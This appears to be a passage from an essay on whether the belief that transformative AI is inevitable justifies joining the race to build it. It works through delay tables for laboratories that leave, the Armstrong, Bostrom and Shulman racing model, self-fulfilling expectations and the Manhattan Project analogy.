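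Drago makes a similar complaint about AI in *Technocalvinism*. He thinks people use inevitability to avoid blame, and he named the essay after John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Anthropic, by contrast, says in its constitution that it takes "full responsibility" for its actions, even though it thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

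But being responsible for a harm is different from being able to prevent it. If the other gunman will certainly fire, a gunman who holds back avoids responsibility for the death but doesn't save the victim. The victim survives only if both hold back.

### Ten laboratories and one month

Suppose ten equal laboratories are nine months from transformative AI, and each reasons that leaving would delay it by only one month. The total delay if several leave depends on how their work fits together:

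| Laboratories that leave | Each leaves a separate gap that takes a month to fill | Those left share the work | Newcomers take over after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 1 month | 3 days |
| 5 | 5 months | 9 months | 15 days |
| 9 | 9 months | 81 months | 27 days |
| 10 | 10 months | AI never arrives | 1 month |

In the second column, the delays add up. In the third, the ten laboratories together do ten units of work a month and need 90 units in all. Nine laboratories take 10 months, five take 18, and one takes 90. The first departure delays AI by a month, but later ones delay it by far more. In the last column, new firms take over the chips and customers, so each departing laboratory's work stops for only a month, and AI would be only a month late even if all ten left.

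A laboratory that says "only a month" could therefore be right about itself in either of the first two cases, but all ten laboratories together give up at least ten months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that even an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Even one extra month may matter. In the earlier example where safety research would be a year late on average, it is ready in time in 16% of cases. One extra month raises this by two percentage points, to 18%, which is a lot for one company to dismiss. Ten extra months raise it to 43%.

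Anthropic's decision to start training its next flagship model at least six weeks late is a small real example. UA.News reports that when Amodei announced it, the company had moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. How much the decision delays the frontier depends on how close Anthropic's rivals are, and Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival were two weeks behind, it would reach the same level two weeks after Anthropic would have, so the frontier would move back by only two weeks. It would move back the full six weeks if every company waited that long.

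Each laboratory could promise to stop if all the others do. If the others refuse, it loses little, but the promise also achieves little. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, dismisses an earlier Anthropic pledge of this kind as one "that never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse. It also points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when the company originally planned to start training. Amodei answers that only a law can ensure that most companies comply. A law could also cover newcomers, which a promise among the existing ten laboratories can't.

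### A model of the race

Adding a competitor can affect safety as well as speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

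A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε / μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1 / n, and in those cases the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance when

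s × e / μ = 1 / n, or s = μ / (e × n)

as long as this is no more than 1. At that level no team can do better by changing its safety alone, a situation known as a Nash equilibrium. With five teams, *e* at 1 and μ at 2, *s* is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

The table uses the model's formulas with μ at 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
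|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and, less obviously, more knowledge of rivals' capabilities all raise the chance of disaster in this model. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a close rival therefore takes almost no precautions, whereas a team that can't see its rivals' capabilities doesn't know how close they are.

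There are exceptions. More teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can also be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own.

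In the model, founding another laboratory can increase the risk of disaster, even if the aim is to make AI safer. If enmity (*e*) is 1, μ is 2, and four teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability, the chance of disaster is 50%. A fifth team raises it to 60%, but could cancel out the increase by reducing everyone's enmity to 0.8. Amodei hopes for a different remedy, that companies will copy each other's safety practices. The model can't test this because it assumes that every precaution slows a team down, whereas some also improve the product, as research on human feedback did for chatbots.

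### Can the belief make itself true?

In this model, somebody always builds AI. A team can choose how careful to be, but it can't prevent AI from being built. People who think AI is inevitable see themselves in the same position, and this can lead them to join a race they would rather nobody ran.

Suppose ten companies would each prefer that nobody built AI, but each would build it if it expected at least one of the others to. They will all build if they all expect others to, and none will build if they all expect nobody to. Either expectation would prove correct, even though the technology and the companies' preferences are the same in both cases.

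Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao has compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, warning that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The comparison fits well. Fear that Germany would build the bomb first helped to start the project and led many of the physicists to join, but Germany had decided against a full-scale programme in 1942. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence of this. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned of it, but nearly everyone else stayed and the project continued.

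A determinist can answer that people believe AI is inevitable because it is, and that their belief no more causes the outcome than astronomers' predictions cause the sun to rise. Barnett and colleagues give evidence for this answer, though they don't make the argument explicitly. Hans von Ohain in Germany ran a jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran one that April. They worked independently, so neither was racing the other to build something he thought was inevitable.

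A company that wants profits would build AI even if it were sure that nobody else would, since it would have the whole market to itself. One such company is enough to ensure that someone builds it. The determinist's answer therefore works well for Google and Microsoft, but less well for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders said they started partly because they expected others to build AI. That expectation probably didn't decide whether anyone would build advanced AI, but it added competitors and made the race start earlier.

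Karpf agrees that technology follows money, but objects that regulations help determine which uses of technology are profitable. A law that made dangerous training runs unprofitable would change what a purely commercial company wants to do, whatever it believed about the future.

### The premise that fails first

Even if somebody is certain to build transformative AI, a new laboratory can still bring the date forward, make its rivals less careful, or help a less safe design become standard. So if the outcome is fixed but its timing and form are not, the first premise to fail is that one's own participation would not affect them.

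Taking part could still be right, but only if the improvement is larger than the harm. In the earlier example, safety research is ready in time in 16% of cases. A company whose work brings AI forward by three months lowers this to about 11%, so its safety work has to add at least five percentage points to make up for it. If it brings AI forward by only three days, its safety work has to add about 0.2 points. The same company could easily meet the lower requirement but not the higher one, and the claim that AI is coming anyway doesn't help us work out which applies.

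Amodei also says that a company can pull its rivals towards safety without being the leader, though less strongly. If so, a company in second place might do nearly as much good while speeding up the field less. Its researchers could also leave to test models at METR or help a government write rules, so working at the company should be compared with the best of their alternatives, not with doing nothing.
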